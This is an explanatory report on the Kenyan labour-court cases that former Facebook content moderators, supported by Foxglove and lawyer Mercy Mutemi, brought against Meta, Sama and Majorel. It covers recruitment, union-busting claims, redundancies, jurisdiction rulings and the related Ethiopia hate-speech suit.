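# Foxglove, Mercy Mutemi and the Kenyan content moderators' cases against Meta

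## Who are Foxglove and Mercy Mutemi, and what do they do for the moderators?

Foxglove is a London legal nonprofit that brings and supports court cases against technology companies and governments. Mercy Mutemi is a Kenyan lawyer who founded the Nairobi firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates. Since 2022, both have backed a group of content moderators, who review posts, often violent or sexual ones, and decide which stay on a platform. The moderators screened Facebook posts in Nairobi, but their contracts were with Sama, an outsourcing firm, not with Facebook's owner, Meta. Such firms hire and manage staff to do another company's work, an industry known in Kenyan law and politics as business process outsourcing, or BPO.

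The campaign runs mainly through two lawsuits in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court (the labour court). The first is the Motaung case, which Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought against Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions and union-busting. The second is the redundancy case, which moderators brought in March 2023 as they were losing their jobs because Sama was giving up moderation. It also names Majorel, the outsourcing firm lined up to take over the work. Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court postponed rulings due in both cases in February 2026. A month later, in a statement carried in BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*, Mutemi's present organisation described both cases as awaiting trial. The moderators' claims about Sama's office therefore remain allegations, though journalists have seen documents that support some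 of them.

### From Meta to a desk in Nairobi

*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), published in TIME magazine, reported that Meta uses more than 15,000 moderators around the world, most of whom work for third parties. One of these was Sama, a Californian company that markets itself as an "ethical AI" supplier. Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, which means tagging images or text so that software can learn from them. Within two years, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, Sama's Nairobi office was moderating content that showed beheadings and child abuse.

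Sama staffed the office by advertising across Africa, directly and through agencies, for people who spoke particular languages and would move to Kenya. By early 2022 nearly 200 moderators worked there. They spoke at least 11 African languages between them and covered all of Sub-Saharan Africa. They logged into software that Facebook had designed, and Facebook staff flew in from Dublin every few months to train them on new policies. Sama's managers usually set a target of about 50 seconds for each item, though employees told Perrigo that it could range from 36 to 70 seconds.

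Payslips showed foreign moderators earning about 60,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax ($528 at the time), or about $2.20 an hour after tax. Kenyans, who got no relocation bonus, took home about $1.46 an hour. Sama says it paid three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Both claims can be true, and the dispute is partly over whether to compare the moderators' pay with wages in Nairobi or at Facebook.

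### Motaung's recruitment and dismissal

Motaung was a South African graduate looking for a first job when he answered an online advertisement for Zulu speakers. He started at Sama in March 2019, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Daniel’s in the Meta lion’s den* (2022). He had expected to remove false information. He says Sama told him what he would be looking at only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Other moderators gave Perrigo similar accounts, and two said they had applied to be "call center agents".

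In July 2019 Motaung and his colleagues started a WhatsApp group, which soon had more than 100 members. Kenyans complained of earning around 30% less than their foreign colleagues, and others objected to compulsory night shifts. Motaung drafted a petition demanding, among other things, that Sama double everyone's pay. It threatened a strike if management did not engage within seven days. He reasoned that Sama could replace any one moderator but not all of them within a month, and that it owed Facebook an uninterrupted service. If everyone stopped work at once, he expected Facebook to ask why and put pressure on Sama.

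The group, now calling itself the Alliance, presented the petition on 30 July. Two executives from San Francisco who had joined that meeting by video arrived in Nairobi within days, and Sama suspended Motaung. Three participants told Perrigo that one of the executives made them choose between the Alliance and their jobs. Signatures came off the petition, and no strike took place. In a letter dated 20 August 2019, Sama dismissed Motaung for gross misconduct, alleging acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and that had endangered its relationship with its client. He also lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya. He says he was drafting the papers to register the Alliance as a union when the letter came.

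Sama and Motaung disagree about why the company dismissed him. Motaung says the idea that he bullied more than 100 colleagues into asking for more money is ridiculous. Sama's own letter is awkward for the company because it mentions his leadership of the Alliance, and Kenyan law protects employees from dismissal over past, present or anticipated union membership. But an organiser can also commit misconduct, and a trial would have to test the evidence that Motaung did.

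TIME published Motaung's account on 14 February 2022. Sama replied within days in a post headed "What TIME got wrong", reproduced in part as Sama's *Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions* (2022). The company called the article "false and misleading", pointed to its certification as a B Corporation, a label for firms that meet set social standards, and said its work had lifted more than 59,000 people out of poverty. Foxglove's *Sama’s response to TIME’s exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) objected that only eight of the post's more than 1,200 words were about Motaung: "to be clear, there was never a strike". Foxglove had a point, since TIME had reported only a threatened strike. But it left out that Sama had already told TIME that it dismissed three employees for violating workplace rules.

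### Foxglove

Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded Foxglove in 2019, according to the organisation's *Cori Crider*. *You can’t outsource responsibility* (Wicker, 2023) reports that Crider and Dark had worked together at the human rights group Reprieve, and that Curling was a public lawyer at the firm Leigh Day. Crider stepped down as director after five years, and Foxglove announced that Dark and Curling would continue as co-executive directors. In *Who We Are*, Foxglove says it uses litigation, campaigning and communication, and admits that going to court "is not right for every problem".

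Foxglove had its first successes in Britain, where in 2020 the Home Office suspended an algorithm for sorting visa applications after Foxglove challenged it. It became interested in moderators through Crider's conversations with them about what the job had done to their mental health. Other campaigners were using privacy law against the platforms, but Curling told Wicker that a challenge "from a labour rights angle" was missing. "Bluntly, no one was suing them," she said of the companies. When Foxglove took up Motaung's case in February 2022, it said it had already spent more than two years helping moderators to speak out.

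Much less is public about Foxglove's finances. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Foxglove* (2023), a directory entry, lists one funder, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and one undated sum of $41,200. The entry is surely incomplete, since that sum could hardly sustain a team of lawyers, technologists and campaigners for long. Foxglove also asks the public for donations. In its announcements about the Kenyan moderators, it does not state what it spends on supporting them, whether it pays the Kenyan lawyers, or who would bear the costs if the moderators lost.

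### Mutemi, her firm and The Oversight Lab

Mutemi told Business Daily in October 2026 that she started her own firm at 25, although senior lawyers had advised her to wait. Before the Meta cases, she was known for digital rights work on free expression, privacy and badly introduced biometric systems. According to Foxglove's *Mercy Mutemi, Nzili and Sumbi Associates*, she considers her most important case to be an attempt to have internet access declared a basic right.

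In the redundancy case, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) shows that Mutemi and Joyce Gathoni appeared for the petitioners, and that Nzili & Sumbi filed the application of 17 March 2023.

She is now also executive director of The Oversight Lab. In *Mutemi* (Owuor, 2026), she describes its work as strategic litigation, meaning cases chosen to change how an industry operates as well as to compensate the people who sue. Its exact starting date is unclear, but it existed by June 2025, when a guest on Tech Policy Press' podcast *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa* (2025) named it among the groups helping tech workers to organise. In March 2026 it asked Kenya's data protection regulator to investigate Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses, after journalists reported that Sama's labellers in Nairobi were watching wearers' intimate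 recordings. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Lab called for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

Who now acts in each case is less clear. *Kenya*, the Dutch research group SOMO's study of technology lobbying, describes The Oversight Lab as representing the workers in the continuing Meta lawsuits. Business Daily describes Mutemi as both head of the Lab and founder of Nzili & Sumbi, but those titles don't show whether the firm is still the advocate on record. Most likely, Mutemi has stayed with the cases while the organisation named in her public statements has changed.

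Foxglove's present role in the two labour cases is even less certain, since the Lab discussed them in its March 2026 statement without mentioning Foxglove. Foxglove still supports a separate High Court suit in Kenya alleging that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, links to material from both Foxglove and The Oversight Lab about that case, which was due back in court on 12 November 2026. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports another suit against Meta and Sama, but it is unclear whether Foxglove or The Oversight Lab is involved.

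### Who does what

Before working with Mutemi, Foxglove had another Kenyan partner. When it announced its support for Motaung, it named the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan public-interest law firm, as its legal partner (Foxglove, 2022). Eight days later, in its reply to Sama, Foxglove promised news of other legal partners. In 2023, Wicker described Nzili & Sumbi as bringing the Motaung case "in partnership with" Foxglove. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, provided psychological and legal support to people who had talked to TIME.

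Press reports often don't distinguish Foxglove's role from that of the Kenyan advocates, who argue the cases in Nairobi. According to one account of the redundancy case, collected by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Foxglove and the Kenyan firm Nzili & Sumbi filed it jointly for 43 moderators, a group that later grew to more than 180. The court's ruling is better evidence, and it lists only Nzili & Sumbi as having filed the application.

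Foxglove's contribution lies mostly outside the courtroom. It published Motaung's story, collected signatures for an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and appealed for other Sama moderators to get in touch. When settlement talks in the redundancy case collapsed in October 2023, Foxglove issued the press statement, which quoted Mutemi, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. It also connects the Kenyans with moderators elsewhere. On 9 and 10 March 2023 it held a summit of moderators in Berlin with the German union ver.di and the nonprofits Superrr Lab and Aspiration, which called it a first step towards an international network. Neither Foxglove nor Mutemi has explained how far Foxglove's lawyers shape the arguments she puts to the judges.

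### The moderators' union

Seven weeks after Berlin, on 1 May 2023, more than 150 moderators met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register a union. Daily Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* put the number at 200. The moderators worked, or had worked, on content from Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT, mostly for Sama or Majorel. Motaung flew in from South Africa. The group became the African Content Moderators Union.

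Outsiders helped the moderators form their union, but their role was limited. Dark "helped organise the summit", according to the press release reproduced by Africa Solutions Media Hub (2023). The release describes Mutemi as the moderators' counsel and legal adviser, and in it she promises to help with registration and bargaining. The Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, an established union, also lent its support, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The workers did the recruiting themselves. Nonprofit Quarterly credits a committee of six former employees with organising hundreds of others, and also attributes the union's constitution and registration papers to the organisers.

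Context's *Mental trauma* reported that by October 2023 those organisers counted about 400 members, some of whom had joined secretly because they feared losing their jobs. Sama told Context that it had "applauded the news" of the union and would engage with it.

After the vote, the union still had to register under Kenya's *Labour Relations Act* (Kenya Law, 2007). About a year after the meeting, the committee's secretary, James Oyange, who had moderated TikTok content at Majorel, told Nonprofit Quarterly that the group had submitted its papers but had no response from the ministry. He suspected that officials saw the union as a threat to investment. He also believed that recruiters had blacklisted him, because friends inside one company told him he had been denied a job there over his public role. It is unclear whether the union has since been registered. In *Auditing African Content Moderators'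 Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) still describe administrative and political obstacles to freedom of association, and judge that the moderators' organising has so far had limited effect. Five of the paper's seven authors belong to the union, so this judgement is unlikely to reflect hostility towards it.

The paper is also the best evidence of what the union does now. Union members worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss nonprofit, to obtain their employment records under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. The researchers argued that the regulation also covered African workers because their employers had European operations. Between November 2024 and March 2025, five former workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance (which had merged with Majorel) and two to Sama. Both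 companies first answered that Kenyan law applied, but then handed over part of what the workers had asked for. Four of the five finally saw a contract or letter of appointment.

Some of the documents that came back bear on the older allegations. In one offer letter, Sama promised 40,000 shillings plus a 20,000 allowance, which matches the payslips TIME had seen. Sama described the work as assisting "our community" and never used the words "content moderation", and Motaung had made a similar complaint about his own recruitment. The confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and lasted five years after the job ended. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that such terms stop workers from comparing hours and targets, which is how union organising usually starts. Five people are far too few to show what was typical, but their documents do show that there were written terms the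 workers had never had copies of. Tighanimine and colleagues suggest using such documents in court.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators* describes a federation founded in 2025 whose members include a Kenyan union, but does not name the union.

### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 several of the same organisers were among the workers who petitioned Kenya's National Assembly over their work labelling text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The petitioners included Richard Mwaura Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, both active in the union, along with Alex Mwaura and Bill Mulinya, according to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*. Sama's Kenyan company had hired them on temporary contracts to read descriptions of sexual and graphic violence and sort them into categories, so that the chatbot could learn what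 to avoid. They said they had received no psychosocial support during the contract and had developed conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder and depression.

The petitioners asked members of parliament to investigate Sama and OpenAI, and to regulate the outsourcing of "harmful and dangerous technology work". Truthout reported that Mutemi, under the name Mercy Sumbi, announced that "we have filed a petition" on the workers' behalf. Foxglove's page on her describes a petition of hers asking the National Assembly to amend the Employment Act for people doing harmful digital work. Foxglove publicly backed the petitioners. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, Dark presented the petition as evidence of the power of organised tech workers and urged reform of outsourcing.

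OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that it recognised this was "challenging work" and had set wellness standards for its annotators, but it did not address the specific claims about missing support. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama said it had never completed its pilot project with OpenAI. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama had cancelled the contract in March 2022, eight months early. The cancellation explains why the project was short, but does not address how Sama treated the people who worked on it. It is unclear what the National Assembly did with the petition.

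## How can Meta be sued in Kenya over workers it did not hire?

The moderators' contracts were with Sama, so they could have brought an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal only against Sama. To reach Meta, Mutemi brought both labour cases as constitutional petitions, which allege a breach of the petitioner's constitutional rights and don't require a contract between the two sides. Naming a respondent in such a petition is easy. Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), an early labour court ruling in the Motaung case, follows a 2014 decision about a country club in which three judges let petitioners name as a respondent anyone they accused of violating their rights.

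Keeping Meta in the case is harder. The moderators have no contract with Meta, so they have to prove that it controlled their work closely enough to be responsible for what happened to them, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Motaung served Meta with a notice to produce documents that he thought would show its relationship with Sama, but he says it did not comply.

### The two petitions

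Motaung's petition, dated 9 May 2022, is against Sama, Meta Platforms Inc in the United States and Meta Platforms Ireland. He sued for himself and for every current and former Facebook moderator engaged through Sama. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists allegations including human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support, union-busting and violations of privacy and dignity. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023) records that he wants 16 remedies, including a declaration that the three companies jointly violated rights under 15 articles of the constitution. Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully, that he could not sue because he was a foreigner living abroad, and that he could not claim for people he had not named.

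The redundancy case concerns how the moderators lost their jobs as well as the work itself. In their account, summarised in Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a Sama manager told a staff meeting on 10 January 2023 that Meta did not want to renew its contract with Sama and that their jobs would end on 28 February. The petitioners call the redundancy of 260 moderators a sham. They say Meta and Sama wanted to get rid of a workforce that had learned its rights from Motaung's case, and that Meta gave the work to Majorel on condition that Majorel hired none of them. The motive is only alleged, and Meta could have had other reasons to change contractor.

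Much of the petition concerns Meta's control over the moderators' work, because that control ties Meta to the dispute. The moderators say they worked inside Meta's own software, which sent them posts directly, tracked their movements and timed each task. They say Meta also wrote the rules they applied and set the performance metrics that appeared on their payslips. In their account, Sama and Majorel are "mere conduits" that shield Meta from liability. TIME's reporting supports the claim about the software, but TIME also found that Sama's managers usually set the time targets, which suggests that control was at least shared.

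The petitioners want each moderator to receive 10 million shillings for unfair labour practices, 20 million for breaches of constitutional rights and 20 million for damage to mental health, with another million for those whom Majorel turned away. They also want a year's gross pay, lifelong treatment for any mental health problems the work caused, and back pay as if they had earned 400,000 shillings a month, more than six times what foreign moderators received. Finally, they want their jobs back, their non-disclosure agreements declared invalid, and psychological support in Nairobi identical to that at Meta's offices in Menlo Park and Dublin.

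An Associated Press report carried by Newsday says that the moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the petition. The petition's fixed sums come to 51 million shillings per moderator, or about $450,000 at the early 2022 exchange rate, so a total of $1.6 billion would require more than 3,500 moderators. Back pay and treatment could hardly make up the difference. The figure may have come from the separate case over the war in Ethiopia, in which, according to Nothias, the petitioners want a compensation fund of 1.6 billion. The 30 former moderators in the later suit that Muthoni reported are asking for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each.

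Reports also disagree about how many people are suing. Forty-three moderators filed the redundancy petition in March 2023. On 11 April others applied to join, nobody objected, and the court admitted them two days later. The April ruling lists 183 petitioners in all, though one name appears twice. Its text says that 183 *others* joined the first 43, which is probably a mistake. The Court of Appeal later wrote that 133 had joined. The list is the best evidence, and it implies that about 140 people joined. Many news reports give a total of 185, which is close to the number on the list.

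### Meta's objections and Mutemi's answers

In both cases, Meta first asked the court to drop it from the suit, before any hearing about conditions in Sama's office. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), is the fullest record of the argument and summarises what Mutemi and Meta's advocate, Ms Onyango, each said.

Onyango began with the companies' locations. Meta Platforms Inc is a Delaware company with its headquarters in California, and Meta Platforms Ireland has its offices in Dublin. Mutemi does not dispute this, but she says it matters little because a digital company can be in several places at once. She relied on *Brecknell*, a 2018 decision in which the Court of Appeal for British Columbia called it "formalistic and artificial" to separate a company's physical presence from its virtual one.

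Meta also says that it does not trade in Kenya. Onyango argued that a foreign company must register under the Companies Act before it can trade there. This argument is weak on its own, since a company can do business without registering. Mutemi pointed to Facebook's millions of Kenyan users, the revenue it earns from them, the digital service tax it pays in Kenya and the key staff she says it has there. She also cited the Australian case *Valve* (2017), in which the Federal Court found that an American company was carrying on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned significant revenue from them. The comparison with Facebook is fair, but neither *Valve* nor *Brecknell* was an employment case, and Kenyan courts do not have to follow either.

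Meta's objection to service, the formal delivery of court papers, was more technical and at first more successful. Meta argued that a Kenyan court has no power over a foreign defendant until the court has permitted service abroad and the defendant has received the papers. Motaung had not asked for permission. He had sent his petition to a Nairobi law firm that had told him it acted for Meta, but Meta then appeared through a different firm and contested service. Mutemi replied that the rule on service abroad, Order 5 rule 21 of the Civil Procedure Rules, set no deadline for requesting permission. She also cited a 1981 Kenyan decision to argue that a company doing business in Kenya has already made itself subject to the Kenyan courts.

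Sama accepted that it was Motaung's employer, and Onyango also said it would be unjust to impose contract terms on a company that had never agreed to them. Mutemi's main answer was a 2005 decision of Kenya's Court of Appeal, *C.P.C. Industrial Products v Kosgei*. As she described it, whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot escape liability when that work harms a worker. If she is right, this is probably her most useful precedent, because it is Kenyan, concerns outsourcing and binds the labour court. However, the February 2023 ruling in the Motaung case cites a different decision, *SBI International v Kisilu*, for the same principle, and mentions *Kosgei* only on whether Sama was Meta's agent. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether *Kosgei* covers Meta's arrangement with Sama.

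Meta's broadest objection is that the Kenyan constitution does not apply to it. Onyango argued that a state cannot normally exercise its powers outside its territory, and that applying the constitution to American and Irish companies would infringe the sovereignty of their home countries. Mutemi answered with *Miguna v Lufthansa* (2021), where a Kenyan judge held that a court acts outside its territory only if the violations happened outside it. Sama had brought Motaung from South Africa to Nairobi, and the harm he complains of happened there. In July 2023, when it refused to pause the redundancy case, the Court of Appeal called Meta's objection "not arguable", since the constitution "binds every person within the Republic". Counsel later quoted that passage in the Ethiopian case, according to Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The passage helps the moderators but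 does not settle whether Meta was "within the Republic".

### What the courts decided about jurisdiction

The first ruling in the Motaung case, given by Justice Jacob Gakeri on 6 February 2023, was a narrower win for Motaung than later accounts suggest. Gakeri held that Motaung had to prove that Meta carried on business in Kenya and had failed to do so. Most of Motaung's documents were unauthenticated printouts from the internet, and none showed a registered office. Gakeri was therefore "not satisfied" that the court had assumed jurisdiction over Meta, meaning the power to hear a case against it. But he refused to remove Meta from the case, because its dealings with Sama were a matter of evidence, and he allowed Motaung to ask for permission to serve Meta with court papers abroad.

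The judge, Gakeri, found that Sama had employed Motaung and that Meta, at first sight, was not a party to the employment contract. He left the point open only because Motaung said he had evidence to the contrary. Nothias writes that Motaung's team successfully argued that Meta was a party to the contract, and convinced the judge with evidence of Meta's extensive operations in Kenya. Kenya Law's text of the ruling doesn't support this account. The words Nothias quotes about Meta's operations come from the judge's summary of Motaung's own case.

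Gakeri required proof that Meta was operating in compliance with the Companies Act. This was hard on claimants, because a foreign company that traded without registering would be harder to sue than one that had obeyed the law. Motaung could still sue by serving Meta abroad, but this delayed him by most of a year.

The redundancy petitioners avoided the problem by asking for permission at the start, and they got it on 20 March 2023. Meta objected again, and on 20 April Justice Mathews Nduma dismissed its objections in much stronger terms than Gakeri had used. He found that the petitioners had properly served Meta, which was already defending itself through Kenyan advocates, and that it was "immaterial" whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. He also held that "privity of contract", meaning that both sides are parties to the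 same contract, is not essential when someone in control of another person is accused of violating their rights. This is the central legal argument in Mutemi's strategy. Nduma left the trial to decide whether Meta was the actual employer and whether it had violated anyone's rights.

Nduma was less confident about his own court's jurisdiction. He wrote that the boundary between the labour court's powers and those of other courts was "in flux and a moving target", and he urged the Supreme Court to settle it. The uncertainty is about which disputes the labour court may hear, not about Meta being foreign. Nduma had to distinguish a recent appeal decision that Meta had cited on the subject.

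Meta appealed in both cases. It also asked the Court of Appeal to halt the Motaung case in the meantime. Motaung objected that he could lose his witnesses during a delay, because the companies were laying off moderators. In July 2023 the court refused to halt the case. The judges accepted that Meta had one arguable ground, about Gakeri's direction to seek permission for service, but they saw no sign that continuing would make the appeal pointless. They also found that Meta had confused whether the court could hear this type of dispute with whether it could hear a case against a foreign company. Everyone agreed that the petition was a labour dispute, and the argument about Meta being foreign needed evidence at trial.

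On 23 January 2024, Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland. Nothias quotes him as calling it "a proper case" for service abroad. Motaung then sent the papers by international courier and email.

### The Court of Appeal's judgment

Three appeal judges dismissed both of Meta's appeals, with costs, on 20 September 2024. According to Kenya Law's text of the judgment, they based their decision on how Meta had argued its applications. Meta had filed no sworn evidence with either one. In the redundancy case, the labour court had treated Meta's application as a preliminary objection, an argument that could end a case on a point of law even if everything the other side says is true. Meta's points did not qualify because they depended on disputed facts.

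The judges listed some of those facts, including whether Meta does virtual business, whether that business reaches into Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether Meta employed the moderators. "These are all matters to be determined in a full hearing," they wrote. They also listed the existence of contracts between Sama and the redundancy petitioners, although Mutemi had told them that her clients' own petition said there were such contracts. They added that a court should strike out a suit only when it is hopeless.

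The judgment allows the labour court to try the claims against Meta, but it did not find that Meta is present in Kenya or that it employed anyone there. Capital News later summarised it as a ruling that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction to hear the matter, which is true in that limited sense. Meta lost the chance to leave the case before a court examined the evidence, but it can repeat all its factual arguments at trial and could win on them. The appeal judgment also means that another labour judge's provisional view, in June 2023, of who employed the moderators cannot be final.

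Suing under the constitution also gives judges more freedom to extend temporary orders. Nduma had extended orders protecting the moderators' jobs until the court decided their application. Meta pointed out that the labour court's rules limit an injunction granted in one side's absence to 14 days, with one extension of no more than 14 days. The Court of Appeal upheld the longer extension because this was a constitutional petition, in which a judge can grant any appropriate relief to protect the rights at stake. Meta's argument would have been much stronger in an ordinary employment claim.

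Meta could have tried to take the matter to the Supreme Court, but it is unclear whether it did. Nothias, reviewing the litigation in 2026, describes no further appeal, and Kenya Law lists no later decision that cites the judgment. The cases went back to the labour court. On 27 April 2026, two months after the court postponed its rulings, allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in a case against Meta and Sama. It is unclear what the court decided, and such a brief report is not good evidence of a final judgment.

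### The case over the war in Ethiopia

The same objection failed in a High Court case that Nzili & Sumbi brought with Foxglove's support, described in *Court says our case challenging Facebook's algorithm spreading death and hate speech*. Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, both Ethiopians, and the Katiba Institute allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified violent posts during the Tigray war, and that such posts led to the killing of Meareg's father in 2021. They want a fund for victims, which allAfrica puts at $2.4 billion. The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) reports that Meta again argued that Kenyan courts cannot hear cases against it because it is not registered there. This time one of its lawyers stated in sworn evidence that it had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, which contradicts Mutemi's claim about key staff, and that its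 contractor there had stopped moderating in March 2023. Meta also said that Facebook's terms of service send disputes to courts in California. On 3 April 2025 Justice L N Mugambi refused to strike out the petition, largely because it concerned decisions by moderators in Kenya that may have had effects outside the country. He referred the case to the Chief Justice for a bench of at least three judges. Sama's office therefore helped to tie Meta to Kenya even in a case that was not about employment. But the petitioners overstated Nduma's 2023 ruling when they told Mugambi it had "conclusively held" that Meta had employees in Kenya, since Nduma had left that question for trial. According to Gathimba, the High Court was to hear Meta's opposition to new evidence on 12 November 2026. The outcome is unclear.

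## Is Meta the moderators' employer, and what have they won so far?

The courts have still not settled whether Meta employed the moderators. In June 2023 a labour court judge found that it did and ordered the companies to keep them in work. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal overturned his ruling because he had decided questions that should have been left for the trial. Reports of a new ruling in the moderators' favour appeared in April 2026, but there is no sign that anyone has paid them compensation since.

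### The redundancies of 2023

Sama told the moderators in its January 2023 notice that it was cutting their jobs because it was leaving moderation to concentrate on computer vision (labelling images for AI). The moderators say it gave the Nairobi labour office a different reason, that it had lost its service contracts. Sama denies telling the moderators that Meta had refused to renew. Both reasons could be true, but the difference matters to the claim that Meta wanted to get rid of the moderators.

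A second notice, on 18 January, moved the last working day from 28 February to 31 March. The moderators say Sama presented the extension as extra time to prepare. Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, later swore that Meta had asked for it so that its new contractor could finish setting up. Both explanations are in Kenya Law's text of the June 2023 ruling.

Sama says it held four consultation meetings between 18 January and 28 February, but it sent the termination notices on 8 February, before the last two. By then the moderators could perhaps have influenced the terms, but hardly the decision. Sama offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of counselling. The moderators say they could collect what they were owed only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company.

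Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* reports that Majorel had recruited 230 people before the moderators sued in March, and that the company put its investment at about 200 million shillings. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, an Ethiopian moderator, says Majorel turned down her application. She and her colleagues say it rejected them because they had worked at Sama. Majorel replied that Lemma's email proved only that it had received her application. It also said it had nothing to do with Motaung or his case.

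### Who employed the moderators?

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who has entered into a contract of service with a worker, including that party's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". Justice Byram Ongaya, who heard the moderators' application for interim orders, took the rest of his test from *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*, a 2006 English decision. The court in that case looked for an obligation to provide paid work, an obligation to do it, and control over how the worker did it. The pay could come through someone else.

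| | The moderators' reading | The companies' reading | Ongaya's finding (since set aside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Sama signed for Meta | Sama signed as the only employer | Sama signed as Meta's agent |
| Work | Meta supplied every post | Meta bought a service from Sama's parent company | Meta owned the work and had to provide it |
| Software | Meta's system assigned and timed tasks | Moderators had to use Meta's system because it was built for this work | Meta provided a "digital workspace" |
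| Supervision | Meta set the rules and targets | Sama's managers tracked the work and enforced standards | Meta controlled the work through its software |
| Pay | Meta supplied the money and the performance data | Sama ran the payroll | Meta paid through Sama |

The moderators' best evidence came from Sama. Alwala accepted that the moderators worked in Meta's software and followed Meta's policies, though she insisted that Sama's managers were in charge. Lemma swore that she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, at no more than 60 seconds each. Sama called this impossible because it would have meant 16-hour days, but that assumes she used the full minute every time. Sama also denied disciplining anyone over their speed.

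The evidence on pay is weaker. Ongaya found that Meta computed each moderator's pay from performance data, yet the typical offer letter promised a fixed 60,000 shillings a month. The data could have determined bonuses, but probably not most of the salary. The moderators also relied on Meta's website, which called outsourcing firms its "partners". But the same passage described reviewers "employed by our partners", which supports Meta's case at least as much as the moderators'.

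Nobody showed Ongaya the outsourcing contracts, and he counted this against the companies. Sama said Meta had hired Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to the Kenyan firm. Ongaya contrasted the case with *Opige v Bollore* (2022), where the labour court had seen the outsourcing agreement and found that the contractor was the sole employer. Meta could therefore improve its position at trial by producing its contract, unless the terms confirm how much control it had.

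Ongaya also had little sworn evidence from the companies. He struck out Meta's affidavit because it was dated a month after it was filed and lacked proof of the Irish notary's authority. He struck out Majorel's affidavits because the advocate who witnessed them had no current practising certificate. Meta's affidavit was mostly legal argument that its lawyers made anyway, but its exclusion is another reason to treat the 2023 findings as provisional.

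### Justice Ongaya's ruling

On 2 June 2023 Ongaya held that the two Meta companies were the moderators' "primary or principal employers" and that Sama was merely their agent. Because the Act counts an agent as an employer, Sama remained responsible too. Publicity about the ruling obscured this. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* called Facebook, not Sama, the "true employer", and NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators* used the same phrase.

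The identity of the employer also affects whether the redundancy was lawful. Under the Act, a redundancy requires that the employee's services have become superfluous. Sama no longer needed moderators, but Meta still did and was moving the work to Majorel. The redundancy could therefore be genuine if Sama was the only employer, but it is much harder to justify if Meta was the employer. Ongaya concluded that, at first sight, the companies had shown no valid reason for it. Foxglove made this provisional finding sound final when it told its supporters that the whole mass sacking was "legally invalid".

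Until the trial, Ongaya ordered that:

- Meta and Sama must not dismiss the moderators or worsen their terms, and any contract about to expire would continue until after the case.
- Meta must not give the work to Majorel or anyone else unless the moderators kept their jobs on the same or better terms.
- Meta, Sama and Majorel must not retaliate against the moderators for suing, and neither Meta nor Majorel could reject qualified applicants for having worked through Sama.
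- Meta and Sama must provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling".
- Meta and Sama must regularise the foreign moderators' immigration status and protect them from deportation.

The last order was urgent because many moderators could stay in Kenya only while they had jobs. Some were Ethiopian refugees who feared revenge at home for removing posts by people fighting in the war. Meta objected that only the immigration department can issue work permits.

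Foxglove said recruiters' text messages had revealed that Majorel kept a blacklist. Ongaya did not need to decide whether the blacklist existed. He granted the order partly because Majorel did not seem to oppose it and partly because it only restated the law against discrimination. He also told government bodies to review how Kenyan law protects people who do digital work, and encouraged the parties to negotiate.

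Foxglove predicted that the ruling could "blow a hole in this entire model" of outsourcing if the court confirmed it at the main hearing. It is not clear that the court has done so. The ruling itself would not have ended outsourcing, since Ongaya wrote that Meta was entitled to outsource recruitment, management and offices. He objected that nobody had shown him how Meta and its contractors divided their duties to the workers. Platforms might be able to meet that objection with better contracts, although some duties, such as workplace safety, could stay with Meta whatever the contracts said.

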